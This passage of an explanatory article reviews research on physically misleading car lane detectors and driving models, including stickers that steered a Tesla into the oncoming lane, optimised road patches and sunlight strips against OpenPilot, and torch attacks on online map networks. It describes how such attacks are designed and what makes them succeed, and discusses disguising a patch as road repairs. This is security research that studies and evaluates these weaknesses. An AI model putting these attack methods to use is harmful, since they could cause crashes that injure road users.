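The explanation is plausible but unproven. The lab only suspected that training was the cause, and Jing and colleagues demonstrated the over-sensitivity without tracing it to worn lines. To test the idea, someone would have to train one network with worn lines and another without, then compare how they respond to the same stray marks. That wasn't possible with the finished software in a Tesla.

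Over-sensitivity is a more likely explanation than a general weakness of neural networks that process images. Whatever they were trained on, these networks often make confident mistakes when someone makes small, carefully chosen changes to a picture. But such changes often look like meaningless noise to a person, whereas these marks were plain bright shapes, rather like the remains of a painted line.

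### Tesla's reply and the missing lines

Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's response alongside its findings. Tesla said the researchers had changed the car's surroundings, for example by putting tape on the road, to make the car behave differently. It called this "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, Tesla also said the report did not qualify for a bug bounty, although it praised the researchers' skill and effort.

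Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was friendlier, writing "Solid work by Keen, as usual", according to the South China Morning Post. Electrek's *Hackers show how Tesla Autopilot can be tricked* describes the lab's backer, Tencent, as a Tesla investor, so the lab was not an obvious opponent of the company.

When Jing and colleagues later sent Tesla their own results, the company confirmed that the marks could change the car's behaviour in Autosteer. It repeated that drivers must pay full attention and did not mention any plan for a fix.

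The researchers accept that a driver who knows about the attack and watches the ground closely may notice the stickers. But they argue that drivers probably pay less attention when the car is steering, and that someone who doesn't know about the attack may see a few small marks and ignore them. The 2019 white paper also criticises the car's design. If the software had recognised that the false line led into the oncoming lane, it could have rejected the line without relying on the driver.

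The researchers put the stickers where no lane lines existed, so the crossroads test did not present the detector with both a sticker and a clear painted line. Tesla does not raise this objection in its published replies. It also applies to the five camera pictures, since the detector had reported no line on the relevant side of any of them before the team added a mark. The two studies show that small marks can produce a false line where the detector otherwise reports none, but not that they can override a visible line. Jing and colleagues left attacks on existing lines for future work. Other researchers have tried to make detectors read marked lanes as bending, using larger patterns such as dirty road patches.

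Gaps in the lines are common, though, and drivers could use Autosteer on roads that had them. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), Tesla told drivers on the car's screen that Autosteer was designed for highways with a central divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic, which rules out crossroads. But drivers could switch it on wherever it detected lane markings, and the board criticised Tesla for not restricting it to the roads it was designed for.

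### The Mountain View crash

The board's report describes a fatal crash on a road nobody had tampered with. On the morning of 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was heading south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autosteer on. An exit lane splits off to the left there, and a gore separates the two lanes. This triangle of paved road lies between white lines and widens towards a concrete barrier. Traffic is not meant to enter it, but at the time it had no diagonal stripes to show this.

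Autosteer turned left into the gore 5.9 seconds before the crash, when the car was about 170 m from the barrier. Two seconds later the car was roughly in the middle of the gore. It no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it began to accelerate towards the speed the driver had set. It gave no warning before it hit a damaged crash cushion in front of the barrier at 71 mph (114 km/h), and the driver died.

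The line between the car's lane and the gore was worn and faded along the first half of the gore, while the line on the far side was easier to see. Tesla's engineers told the NTSB that Autosteer had probably lost its prediction of the lane for a moment, identified a stronger line on the left side of the gore, or both.

This could pull a car off course if it steers by the midpoint rule. In a 3.6 m lane, a centred car is 1.8 m from the true left line. If the detector misses that line and reports the far side of a gore 1 m wide, the left line appears to be 2.8 m away, and the midpoint moves (2.8 − 1.8) / 2 = 0.5 m to the left. Where the gore is 2 m wide, the shift is 1 m. Once the car has moved far enough, the true left line is on its right, and the gore resembles a lane. The Tesla at the crossroads ended up on the wrong side of a real line in much the same way.

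This is only a possible reconstruction. The NTSB could not establish exactly why Autosteer turned left or how low sunlight had affected the camera. The Almanac, a local newspaper, reported that damage to the car's computer had left investigators without video that might have helped. The board concluded that the missing diagonal stripes probably did not contribute to the crash. It did not list the worn line among its formal findings, and attributed the steering error more broadly to limitations of Autopilot's vision software.

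The crash supports one part of the researchers' case, because Autosteer followed lines into a place where no car should go and nothing else in the system stopped it. But it is weak evidence that Tesla's detector was over-sensitive, since all the lines were real and the problem may have begun when the detector missed a worn one. It even casts some doubt on the idea that the detector was especially good at finding worn lines. Tesla's version numbers give the year and week of release, so the crashed car's software was only about four weeks newer than the version the lab had tested.

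This crash also provides evidence for both sides of the argument about drivers. The man who died had told family and a friend that Autopilot kept steering towards the gore. The car's records show two similar turns to the left on his commutes in the preceding weeks, apparently near the same place. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he corrected the steering within two seconds, as Tesla says a driver should. On the day of the crash he had nearly six seconds to do so. The NTSB found that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone, and that the car had no effective way of checking whether he was paying attention.

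### Newer Tesla software

Two days after the crashed car received its last update, Tesla released version 2018.10.4 to improve recognition of poor and faded lane markings. Tesla tried 13 times to send it to the car before the crash, but the connection was too poor. The NTSB could not say whether Tesla's later software changes would have prevented the crash. By 27 March 2019, two days before the lab announced its findings, Tesla had installed that version on 99.8% of its cars in the United States, so almost none of them still used the software from the false-line tests.

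It isn't clear how this update affected the problem with stickers. Better recognition of faded lines could have made the detector even more likely to report a line from a few marks. But the update also improved the software's estimates of the shape of the road ahead, which might have helped it reject a line that led the wrong way.

In June 2018, version 2018.23 added an immediate alert if the driver's hands were off the wheel when the car detected an unusual lane line. The car also gave the alert if it found neither a valid lane nor a vehicle to follow. The alert might have helped at the crossroads, but only if the software had classified the line of stickers as unusual. The 2021 paper did not test this because it used only the older version.

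The false-line tests are good evidence that a production car once followed small stickers into the wrong lane. But version 2018.6.1 of Tesla's software is more than eight years old, and neither the tests nor the 2018 updates show whether a Tesla sold in 2026 would do the same.

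## Patterns that bend a correctly marked lane

The stickers that misled a Tesla lay at a crossroads, where no painted line conflicted with them. Sato and colleagues asked whether a pattern could also mislead a car in a lane with clear, correct lines. They designed a "dirty road patch" that looks like an asphalt repair with pale stains. In simulation, it made OpenPilot leave its lane almost every time. But they never drove a real car over a full-size patch, so the evidence for the attack comes from several partial tests.

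### How stains can bend a lane

The patch leaves the real lines visible. Where it would cover a line, the team redrew the line in the same place, and they kept the stains darker than the paint. A driver still sees an ordinary lane. But a neural network estimates a line's shape from the whole picture, including the asphalt beside the paint, so the right arrangement of stains can shift its estimate without hiding the line.

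A pattern can also distort both lines at once. If e_left and e_right are the detector's errors at some distance ahead, the midpoint rule gives the error in the path:

e_path = ½ (e_left + e_right)

When both lines appear to bend the same way by the same amount, averaging them does not reduce the error. In the earlier example, only one line was misjudged, so the path shifted by 0.45 m at a distance of 30 m. The same error in both lines shifts it by 0.9 m.

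Sato and colleagues used a computer search to find stains that bent the path as sharply as possible. The search depends on calculating how a small change in the stains would change the result, which is possible for the neural network but not for the steering controller. The team therefore targeted the slope of the path, which the controller steers to match, instead of the steering angle. This is a white-box attack because the search requires access to the network's internals.

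### Why one misread picture does little

OpenPilot can turn the steering wheel by only 1.25 degrees between camera frames, which moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 mm at 45 mph.

A rough calculation gives the same figure. Suppose the steering wheel turns 15 degrees for every degree at the front wheels, and the axles are 2.7 m apart, which are both typical values. The front wheels then turn by 1.25 / 15 = 0.083 degrees, or 0.00145 radians. Dividing by the distance between the axles gives the curvature of the car's path, 0.00054 per metre. At 45 mph the car covers about 1 m between pictures, so it drifts:

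½ × 0.00054 × 1² = 0.00027 m, or about 0.3 mm

If the software reads the next picture correctly, it starts to undo even this.

The drift grows quickly if the misreading continues, because the steering angle keeps increasing. With the steering turning at its maximum rate, the drift after a time *t* is:

y(t) = v² ω t³ / 6L

Here *v* is the car's speed, *L* the distance between the axles and ω the rate at which the front wheels' steering angle changes, about 0.029 radians per second under the same assumptions. At 65 mph, the car needs at least 0.79 seconds to drift the 0.735 m to the edge of a highway lane. At 45 mph on a local road, it needs 0.73 seconds to drift 0.285 m. The detector therefore has to be wrong in about 15 pictures in a row.

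During those 15 pictures, the car is turning and the patch appears in a different position in each one. A pattern that works from the middle of the lane might stop working once the car has moved half a metre to the left. To allow for this, Sato and colleagues built a closed-loop test from recorded drives. Their software converted each recorded picture to a view from above, added the patch, converted the picture back to the camera's view and gave it to OpenPilot. A simple model of the car's motion then calculated where the resulting steering would take the car. The software shifted and rotated the next picture to match the new position, and repeated the process.

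This method leaves gaps at the edges of the picture, but OpenPilot crops those away. It also produced more effective patches. At the largest size compared, patches that took the car's movement into account succeeded in 100% of cases, against 50% for patches optimised for random variations of a single picture. At a third of that length, the success rates were 66% and 0%.

### Results on recorded drives

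The recordings came from a Toyota RAV4 that people had driven between San Jose and San Francisco. Sato and colleagues chose 40 ten-second clips with no vehicle close ahead, half from highways and half from local roads. In each clip, they tried to push the car to the left and to the right, which made 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the car reached the edge of its lane within 2.5 seconds, the time they allow a driver to react, even without a crash.

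The researchers tested three versions of the patch with fainter or stronger stains. The faintest succeeded in 78 of 80 scenarios (97.5%) and took 0.903 seconds on average. The two stronger versions succeeded every time, averaging just under 0.89 seconds. These averages exceed the minimum times calculated above by little more than a tenth of a second, so the patches must have kept the steering close to its limit almost from the start.

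Steering at the limit for 0.79 seconds at 65 mph would be a violent swerve, with a sideways acceleration of about 7 m/s², or 0.7 g. The team's motion model assumes that tyres roll exactly in the direction they point, but real tyres slip in such a swerve, so the car would probably move sideways more slowly.

The patches still succeeded in 95% of scenarios when the team added random errors that left the car an average of one metre from its predicted course. When they varied the starting point across almost the whole width of the lane, the success rate stayed at 88% or higher.

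Sato and colleagues also tried plain white lines on the same marked roads. For each scenario, they tested many straight lines within the patch area and kept the one that worked best. Long lines succeeded in 54% of scenarios, but lines a third as long succeeded in only 2.5%. This suggests that a false line usually has to be long to override a real one, at least in OpenPilot.

### From a printed patch to a collision

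In these tests, the patch existed only in altered pictures. To test a printed one, the team built a 1:12-scale paper road and pointed OpenPilot's own camera at it from a tripod. With the patch in place, both detected lines bent to the left and OpenPilot output a steering angle of 24.5 degrees, close to the 23.4 degrees predicted in simulation. Without the patch, the angle was 0.9 degrees to the right.

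The patch worked from 45 camera positions and under 12 light levels. But the brightest level was 1,210 lux, typical of a cloudy midday, and bright sunlight is roughly a hundred times stronger. The camera also stood still, so the test shows that the detector misreads a printed patch but not that a car would follow it.

To simulate the collisions, the team connected OpenPilot to LGSVL, a driving simulator that models tyres and vehicle motion in more detail. The car hit a concrete barrier on a simulated highway and a lorry in the oncoming lane on a simulated local road. Both attacks succeeded from all 18 starting positions, after 0.97 seconds on the highway and 1.36 seconds on the local road. Without the patch, the car stayed within 2 cm of its course. These patches were almost twice as long as the longest in the recorded drives, so the 100% success rate doesn't apply directly to the smaller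 ones.

The last test used a real Toyota Camry on a quiet dead-end road, with cardboard boxes just outside its lane. The team fed the car the lane lines that OpenPilot had reported during a simulated attack, in place of the live ones, so there was no patch on the road. They did this partly because they had no access to a private test track and wanted to avoid blocking a public road.

The Camry hit the boxes in all ten trials, five times with its front and five times with its side. In ten other trials without the false lane lines, it never hit the boxes. Its automatic emergency braking was switched on but never activated. The forward collision warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. The lane departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same false lane lines as the steering.

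In these trials, one car's safety functions did not rescue it once its steering was following a false lane. The trials don't show that a patch would produce that false lane on a real road, because the replayed lines did not depend on what the camera recorded. Cardboard may also have made the test harder for the braking system, since it reflects radar much more weakly than metal. The car was travelling at only 28 mph, the lowest speed at which OpenPilot would operate in it.

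### Four detector designs compared

These results all concern OpenPilot. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021), by two members of the group, extended the work to four published lane detectors with different designs. SCNN classifies every pixel as part of a line or not. UltraFast searches each row of the image for one point on each line. PolyLaneNet fits curves directly, as OpenPilot did. LaneATT starts with straight candidate lines and adjusts them.

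Sato and Chen tested each detector against a white-box patch, a black-box patch and a black-box drawn line. The black-box searches tried many patterns and used the detector's output to improve them. For the closed-loop test, they connected each detector to OpenPilot's steering and used 20 recorded highway drives, with attacks meant to steer the car left and attacks meant to steer it right. An attack counts as a success in the table only if the car drifted at least 0.735 m in the intended direction within 2.5 seconds. "Accuracy" is the share of sampled points on the car's own lane lines that the detector placed within 20 pixels of their true position in pictures without an attack.

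| Detector | Accuracy on fixed images | Closed-loop failure without attack | White-box patch succeeds | Black-box patch succeeds | Drawn line succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94% | 20% | 78% | 53% | 90% |
| SCNN | 89% | 30% | 78% | 43% | 58% |
| UltraFast | 87% | 25% | 75% | 50% | 83% |
| PolyLaneNet | 72% | 5% | 48% | 25% | 30% |

PolyLaneNet was the least accurate detector on fixed images, but a car using it was the hardest to steer out of its lane. LaneATT, the most accurate detector on those images, had the highest failure rate, or tied for the highest, under every attack. A drawn line misled it in 90% of scenarios, perhaps because its method starts from straight lines.

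The rates of failure without an attack are worryingly high. The car counted as failing if it strayed 0.735 m from the human driver's course, and the driver did not always keep to the middle of the lane. Sato and Chen also blame errors in the motion model. Even so, a detector that fails in 30% of ordinary drives does not represent a commercial product well, and it may be easier to mislead. PolyLaneNet's tendency to output straight lines also suits highways, which are mostly straight.

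The 20-pixel rule explains part of the mismatch. It gives a distant point the same weight as one just ahead of the car, although the nearby point matters more for steering. It also ignores the direction of the error. A detector that places both lines too far out by the same amount can score zero even though the midpoint between them is correct. If the detector instead bends both lines slightly to the left, most points may still be within 20 pixels of the true lines, but the car will follow the bend.

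Sato and Chen overstate the mismatch between the accuracy and driving results when they call them "totally the opposite" of each other. UltraFast had the lowest accuracy under drawn lines, at 58%, and was also easy to steer out of its lane. Under white-box patches, PolyLaneNet had the second-highest accuracy. The two tests also used different sets of road images, so some of the mismatch may come from the different roads.

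Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, addressed the last problem by adding lane labels to recorded drives to measure accuracy and driving on the same roads. For ordinary pictures, they report a correlation of −0.55 or below between accuracy and the car's largest deviation, and conclude that optimizing for accuracy may have made driving worse. This is confusing, because a negative correlation would normally mean that more accurate detectors deviate less.

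Their conclusion fits the table above, where accuracy and failure without an attack correlate at +0.80. But that figure depends on PolyLaneNet alone, and the correlation is negative among the other three detectors. Four detectors are too few to show that accuracy harms driving.

Sato and Chen found that, under attack, accuracy on fixed images had a correlation of at most 0.08 with how far the car drifted, which was not statistically significant. They propose a different score that is still quick to calculate. It lets the detector steer for one image, then has the car follow the true lane, and records how far the car strays. This score had a correlation of at least 0.38 with the full closed-loop result. That is a clear improvement, but at the lower end it explains only about 14% of the variation, so it can't replace a closed-loop test.

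### Strips of sunlight

Lane detectors can also mistake light for paint. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024, revised for IEEE in 2026) describes a "negative shadow", a bright strip of sunlight inside a larger shadow. Sunlight passes through slots in a canopy beside the road and forms strips on the asphalt that look like lane lines. In the tests, these false lines fell in lanes that already had real ones.

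The team started with pictures and three detectors: CLRerNet, HybridNets and TwinLiteNet. They used a computer search that varied the shape and position of a strip to find strips that all three detectors reported as a line. The search found some, but most candidates failed. In one test of 2,000 different strips, 403 (20%) misled TwinLiteNet, 263 (13%) misled CLRerNet and 211 (11%) misled HybridNets.

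The same test provides good evidence that the strips' brightness misleads the detectors. When the team reduced the contrast of the successful strips without changing their shape, 99% of the errors disappeared in TwinLiteNet and HybridNets, and 84% in CLRerNet. Adjusting an equally large area elsewhere on the road removed 2% to 18% of the errors.

The researchers attribute the effect to software that removes shadows from pictures before the detector looks for lines. Such software can mistake a bright area within a shadow for normal road and preserve it. But the researchers acknowledge that their test did not isolate any particular shadow-removal step. A simpler explanation is that a long bright strip on dark asphalt looks like paint.

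In the driving simulator CARLA, a newer version of OpenPilot (0.9.5) mistook a single strip for a line but soon returned to the real line or the kerb. The false line fixed to the road in the earlier example also shifts the path by only a limited amount. When there were two parallel strips, the software treated the space between them as its lane and ignored the real one.

The simulated car then failed to complete a left turn, drifted into oncoming traffic or left the road, depending on where the strips lay. Longer strips succeeded more often. At the greatest length tested, the average success rate was 93.33%, which would correspond to 14 of the 15 combinations of speed and scenario. The off-road attack carried little risk at low speeds.

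On a miniature road, the team used magnets to move a Comma 3X, the device that runs OpenPilot, past two strips of lamplight. The device began to mistake the strips for lane lines after 10 cm at 757 lux and after 64 cm at 40 lux. The magnets controlled its course, so its steering decisions had no effect on where it went.

They also tested a real Honda Civic with the same device, in a private area laid out like a street. OpenPilot first identified the painted lines correctly. It then detected a strip in place of one line, and later another strip in place of the other, and steered between the strips into cardboard barriers. Unlike the Camry trials, this test used a real pattern on the ground and a car that steered by it.

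The painted lane was only 1.6 m wide, though, less than half the width of a typical American highway lane and narrower than the Civic itself, which is about 1.8 m wide. OpenPilot may stop following such an implausibly narrow lane more readily than a normal one. The paper describes only one sequence of events and gives neither a success rate nor the car's speed. The test shows that strips of sunlight can change a real car's path, but it is weak evidence that they would do so on a properly marked road.

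The method also could work only when the sun is bright enough and at a suitable angle. In five years of sunlight records for five American cities, the team found that these conditions held for about 2% to 4% of daylight, depending on the city, with the canopy at the lower of two heights. At the greater height, they held for 9% to 17%. In twelve hours of daylight, that is about 15 minutes to two hours. The strips move with the sun, so they may line up with the lane for only part of that time.

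### What the attacker has to know

For the dirty road patch, Sato and colleagues assume that the attacker has a complete copy of the driving software and a recording of the target road, and that the targeted car is travelling at the speed limit. OpenPilot's code is public, but someone attacking another system would have to buy or rent a car that uses it and reverse-engineer the software, as the Tencent researchers did with a Tesla.

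An attacker may not need an exact copy of the target system. The method produced successful patches for three versions of OpenPilot with different networks, and a patch made for one version worked on another in 63% of cases on average. All three versions came from the same developer, so patches may work less often on a car from another company.

The four published detectors provide a broader comparison because their designs differ more. *WIP*, a 2022 workshop version of the comparison by Sato and Chen, reports that white-box patches made for one detector misled another in 48% to 95% of scenarios. A drift to either side counted as success, which made success easier. A line drawn for LaneATT misled PolyLaneNet in 90% of scenarios, whereas lines designed for PolyLaneNet misled it in only 48%. PolyLaneNet therefore looks robust partly because the search was bad at finding its weaknesses.

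Knowing a detector's internals didn't always help, either. Drawn lines chosen by a black-box search worked better than white-box patches against LaneATT and UltraFast. The black-box search still needs access to the detector's output, but a simple line is easier to make than a calculated pattern of stains.

Sato and Chen note that the two research detectors that best resisted drawn lines used the same approaches as Tesla's detector at the time, which worked pixel by pixel, and OpenPilot's, which fitted curves. They suggest that the companies chose these designs carefully. However, they tested only one detector of each type, did not test Tesla's network, and offer no evidence of why either company chose its design.

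The search for sunlight strips used only the outputs of three lane detectors, and the strips it selected then misled OpenPilot, which was not used in the search. This is better evidence that the patterns transfer between systems than tests on older versions of the same program. The strips probably transfer because they resemble paint, which every lane detector has to recognise.

### What a driver would notice

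Sato and colleagues showed 100 people a series of still pictures from a driver's viewpoint and asked whether they would take over from the automated steering. With the strongest stains, fewer than 25% said they would take over just before the patch took effect. With the two fainter versions, fewer than 15% said they would take over 2.5 seconds before the car would have left its lane, about the same as with a clean road patch.

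The participants may have been more trusting than average, because the team excluded anyone who wanted to take over when there was no patch. They also couldn't feel a steering wheel. Comparing 0.9 seconds with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds assumes that the driver starts reacting only when the car begins to drift. A driver who distrusts the stained asphalt could take over earlier, but the survey suggests that few would.

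In the test of the sunlight strips, 60 people watched videos of simulated drives and pressed a key whenever something seemed abnormal. In clear weather, 20% reacted to drives with the strips, compared with 14% for the same kind of drive without them. On a wet road, 15% reacted to the strips.

The simulated car moved at only 8 to 10 km/h in the videos with strips, so viewers had longer to look than they would at normal speeds. But *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* tested only whether people noticed the light on the road. A large slotted canopy might attract attention, and the swerve would warn a driver whose car followed the strips.

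### Whether it would be legal

Putting a dirty road patch on a public road without permission is illegal. Sato and colleagues cite California's vandalism law and imagine the attacker posing as a road crew. They argue that the patch is easier to disguise than graffiti because it looks like a repair. The disguise might reduce the risk of being caught, but it adds deception to the offence, and the attacker would still have to stand in a traffic lane to lay the patch.

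The shadow researchers present their method as a way around this, since the canopy stands on private land and nothing touches the road. They call it legal at one point and a "legal gray zone" at another. They cite rules on how close to a boundary people may build, but those rules don't address putting up a structure to cause crashes. A person who knowingly endangers traffic could well face prosecution wherever the canopy stands. The canopy would also be an obvious place for investigators to start, since it is fixed beside the road.

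## Driving systems without a separate lane detector

The patches, stickers and strips of sunlight described so far misled software that finds lane lines and then steers by them. Some driving systems have no separate lane detector. End-to-end driving models turn the camera picture into steering or a path. Other systems draw their own map of the road as they drive, or use a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in pictures and text and can describe a scene in words before it chooses an action. All of these designs depend heavily on cameras, and researchers have misled each of them by changing what the cameras record. But most of the evidence comes from simulators and recorded drives, and only some of it concerns marks on the road surface.

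### Black lines in a simulator

In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) added black lines to roads in the CARLA simulator. They tested the two end-to-end models that came with version 0.8.2, both of which used only a camera. One had learned by imitating human drivers in the simulator, and the other by trial and error with rewards for good driving.

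The team drew either one black line or two parallel ones rather than calculating an elaborate pattern, then worked through the possible positions and angles to see which made the car crash. For right-hand corners, it compared 375 versions of the double line. The tests covered two maps and three kinds of weather, and the team chose situations in which the models made few errors when the road was clean.

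To rank the lines, Boloor and colleagues added up the model's steering over all the pictures in which the line was visible:

S = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n

Each *s* is the steering in one picture, positive for right and negative for left. At a steady speed, the car turns roughly in proportion to the steering in each picture, so the total indicates how far it has turned, and the line with the lowest total should push it furthest to the left. The team also recorded three levels of harm: entering the opposite lane, leaving the road, and hitting something. The lines with the lowest steering totals looked very similar to those that caused the hardest collisions.

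In one right-hand corner, the imitation model's steering was +0.58 on the clean road and −0.18 with two black lines in view. Suppose a 90-degree corner takes 20 pictures at +0.58, which gives a total of 11.6. If the lines flip the steering to −0.18 in eight of those pictures, the total drops to:

12 × 0.58 − 8 × 0.18 = 5.52

The car then turns by only about 43 degrees and leaves the corner pointing well across the road. The picture counts are made up for this example, and a real model might start to correct its steering during the turn.

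Double lines did more harm than single ones. The model trained by imitation performed better than the one trained by rewards, but some lines misled both. The cars were far more likely to leave the road or crash in right-hand corners than in left-hand corners or on straight roads.

To find out why such plain marks worked, Boloor and colleagues traced the imitation model's strongest internal responses back to the parts of the image that caused them. On the clean road, the model mainly followed the curve of the double yellow centre line. With the black lines present, its strongest responses came from those lines and resembled its responses to the kerb in an ordinary left-hand corner, where it steered at −0.24. They suspect that the model mistook the lines for a kerb and steered away from them. This would also help explain why left-hand corners were safer, since steering left is correct there.

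The explanation is based on a case study of one corner, but it accounts for why such a simple attack worked. A line only had to resemble something the model had learned to steer by. The imitation model also computed its steering from the current image alone, so it couldn't detect that a "kerb" had appeared in the middle of the road.

Boloor and colleagues are inconsistent about how visible the lines are. They first call the lines unsuspicious because they look like tread marks, then describe them in the results as conspicuous and easy for people to distinguish. They did not show the lines to any drivers. A follow-up paper, *Attacking vision-based perception in end-to-end autonomous driving models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2020), replaced the exhaustive search with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose what to try next. Both studies used only simulation,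 and the original models are now more than seven years old.

### A real car on an unmarked street

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) tested an end-to-end model in a full-size Volkswagen Passat. The network followed the 2016 DAVE-2 design and had learned to steer from 150 drives. The test street had parked cars, three curves and no lane markings, so the model had to steer by the general appearance of the road.

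The researchers altered the camera picture before it reached the model. Their 41 camera effects mostly imitate weather, blur and sensor faults, but they also include dotted lines and zigzags. Some effects that barely changed the model's output on recorded pictures caused lane departures or collisions when the model was steering the car, while others that changed the output a lot had little visible effect on the drive.

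Sato and Chen found a similar mismatch for lane detectors. One reason may be that an average can hide the errors that matter. Suppose a model's steering is wrong by 0.02 in 95 pictures and by 0.5 in five consecutive ones. Its average error is:

(95 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.044

Another model might be wrong by 0.05 in every picture, alternating between left and right. Its average error is higher than the first model's, but its errors largely cancel out, while the first model makes the car swerve.

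The Passat experiment is better evidence than CARLA of how an end-to-end model behaves in a real vehicle, but software added the lines and zigzags to the image, so it did not test paint on the street. A pattern added this way may also stay in the same part of the image, whereas a real mark appears larger and lower in the image as the car approaches.

### Maps drawn while driving

Many self-driving cars rely on detailed maps that are expensive to make and soon go out of date. Developers have therefore turned to online map construction, in which a neural network draws the map from the car's sensor data during the drive. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, found a weakness in these networks and triggered it with a torch or a printed patch at the roadside. Neither attack used paint or anything else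 on the road surface.

Here, a scene is asymmetric if one edge of the road turns away while the other stays fairly straight, as at a fork, a merge or the entrance to a car park. It is symmetric if the left and right edges have similar or mirrored shapes, as on a straight road or at a regular crossroads.

The networks tended to draw asymmetric roads as symmetric even when nobody interfered. Lou and colleagues tested them on 100 asymmetric and 100 symmetric scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. MapTR, a widely used map network, drew 31 of the asymmetric scenes as symmetric according to the paper's table, or 35 according to its text. It made the opposite mistake in 19 scenes. VectorMapNet, an older network, drew 60 asymmetric scenes as symmetric and made the opposite mistake in seven.

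In effect, the network fills in an edge it cannot see properly by copying the edge it can see. If *w* is the width of the road and positions to the left are positive, the copied right edge is:

y_right(d) = y_left(d) − w

When the left edge is straight, the copied right edge is straight too, so the map omits a turning on the right. The torch and the patch made this error more likely by disturbing the camera's view of the turning. The researchers also tried to make the network draw a turn too early, so that the planned path would cross the true edge of the road.

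The researchers measured the effect on planning with MapTR and a conventional path planner. On images without the attack, the planner failed to reach at least one of its goals in 27% of asymmetric scenes. Under the disappearing-turn attack, that figure rose to 44% with either the torch or the patch. The abstract describes the attack as making up to 44% of routes unreachable, but the attack added only 17 percentage points.

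For the early turn, the torch raised the share of scenes in which the planned path crossed the true road edge from 10% to 27%, and the patch raised it to 21%. A search for torch positions that ignored the shape of the road reached 22% with the same number of attempts, so glare alone seems to explain most of the torch's effect in this test. The equivalent search with the patch reached only 11%, so knowing about the asymmetry mattered more for the patch.

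Settings chosen for MapTR also partly worked on VectorMapNet. They increased the share of scenes with an unreachable goal by up to 15 percentage points but had no significant effect on unsafe paths. Adding lidar to another map network reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

The most relevant result for end-to-end driving comes from VAD, a model that plans a path and draws a map as a by-product. Under attack, the average distance between its planned path and the reference path over the next three seconds rose from 0.77 m to 3.71 m. VAD was planning from recorded images, not driving a car. The result shows that the attack affected its planning, but not that a car would have ended up 3.71 m off course, since it would have made new plans as it moved.

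The physical tests covered less of the system, measuring only errors in the map at one chosen moment per scene. Lou and colleagues took a test car with six cameras to eight asymmetric scenes on closed roads in an industrial park. They set up a real torch or printed patch in each scene and gave the pictures to MapTR. The torch produced a falsely straight road in all eight scenes and the patch in seven, although MapTR had already made that mistake in one scene without interference. The torch produced a false early turn in three scenes and the patch in two. The car did not steer by the false maps, and the researchers acknowledge that the effect weakens once the car has passed the torch or patch.

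They also found that a passing vehicle could cause the same error by briefly hiding the turning. The weakness is more important than the attack alone would suggest, because the error can occur in ordinary traffic.

A lack of variety in the training data probably contributes. Only about a fifth to a quarter of the frames were asymmetric, and MapTR assigned higher confidence to its wrong symmetric maps than to its asymmetric ones. Further training on 2,471 asymmetric frames reduced the share of attacked scenes with an unreachable goal by up to 11 percentage points, but the share with an unsafe path by at most three.

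The study is only indirect evidence about paint and salt, because the torch and patch work mainly by disturbing the view of a real road edge, while a mark on the road adds something that looks like an edge or a line. A map network that relies heavily on context could reject a stray line because it doesn't fit the rest of the road, or could redraw the rest of the road to match the line. Lou and colleagues did not test which happens.

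### Tyre marks, cracks and shadows

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied misleading road scenes that occur without an attacker. Their benchmark, LanEvil++, extends LanEvil, which an overlapping team presented in 2024. LanEvil contained the same four groups of illusions but tested only lane detectors. The new version adds video clips and more than 40,000 questions and answers for testing vision-language models. Because LanEvil++ builds on LanEvil, its results for lane detectors do not independently confirm the earlier ones.

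The benchmark contains 14 types of illusion, all made in CARLA:

- Road damage: cracks, repairs, tyre marks and guard rails
- Traffic obstruction: pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles
- Shadow: from streetlights, fences, railings and wires
- Reflection: from sunlight, streetlights and vehicles

Only the cracks, repairs and tyre marks are physical marks on the road. Some of the railing and wire scenes also have bright strips between the shadows, much like the sunlight strips in the canopy study.

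Zhang and colleagues tested seven lane detectors, including SCNN, LaneATT and UltraFast, three of the designs Sato and Chen had compared. They also tested four vision-language models for driving: DriveLM, Dolphins and two versions of OmniDrive. The table shows the average drop in percentage points for each group of illusions, calculated from the published results for each model.

| Illusion group | Lane detectors, accuracy | Lane detectors, F1 score | Vision-language models, GPT score |
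|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Traffic obstruction | 3.0 | 7.2 | 3.3 |
| Shadow | 7.2 | 12.8 | 0.6 |
| Reflection | 6.9 | 13.4 | 2.9 |

Accuracy follows the same 20-pixel rule as in Sato and Chen's tests. The F1 score is stricter because a line counts as found only if more than 85% of its points are correct, and the score also penalises false lines. If an illusion displaces 16 of a line's 100 points, accuracy drops to 84%, but the whole line counts as missed in the F1 score. Shadows reduce accuracy the most, and Zhang and colleagues call them the most disruptive illusion, but reflections reduce the F1 score slightly more.

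The averages also don't show how much the losses grew with severity. The detectors lost 2.5 points of accuracy at the mildest of five levels and 19.1 at the most severe, where their F1 score fell by 33.9 points. The largest drop for any single detector in any one group was GANet's loss of 17.8 F1 points to reflections.

The smaller drops for the vision-language models don't mean that they are harder to mislead. The GPT score is ChatGPT's rating of how closely a model's answer matches the expected one, and many questions are about the weather, other vehicles or the general scene. A model can answer those correctly and still misjudge a lane. In one example, tyre marks caused DriveLM to misjudge the lane. It is also unclear how new the scenes were to the models, because the paper describes the material for them as a test set only but also says that the team fine-tuned them on LanEvil++.

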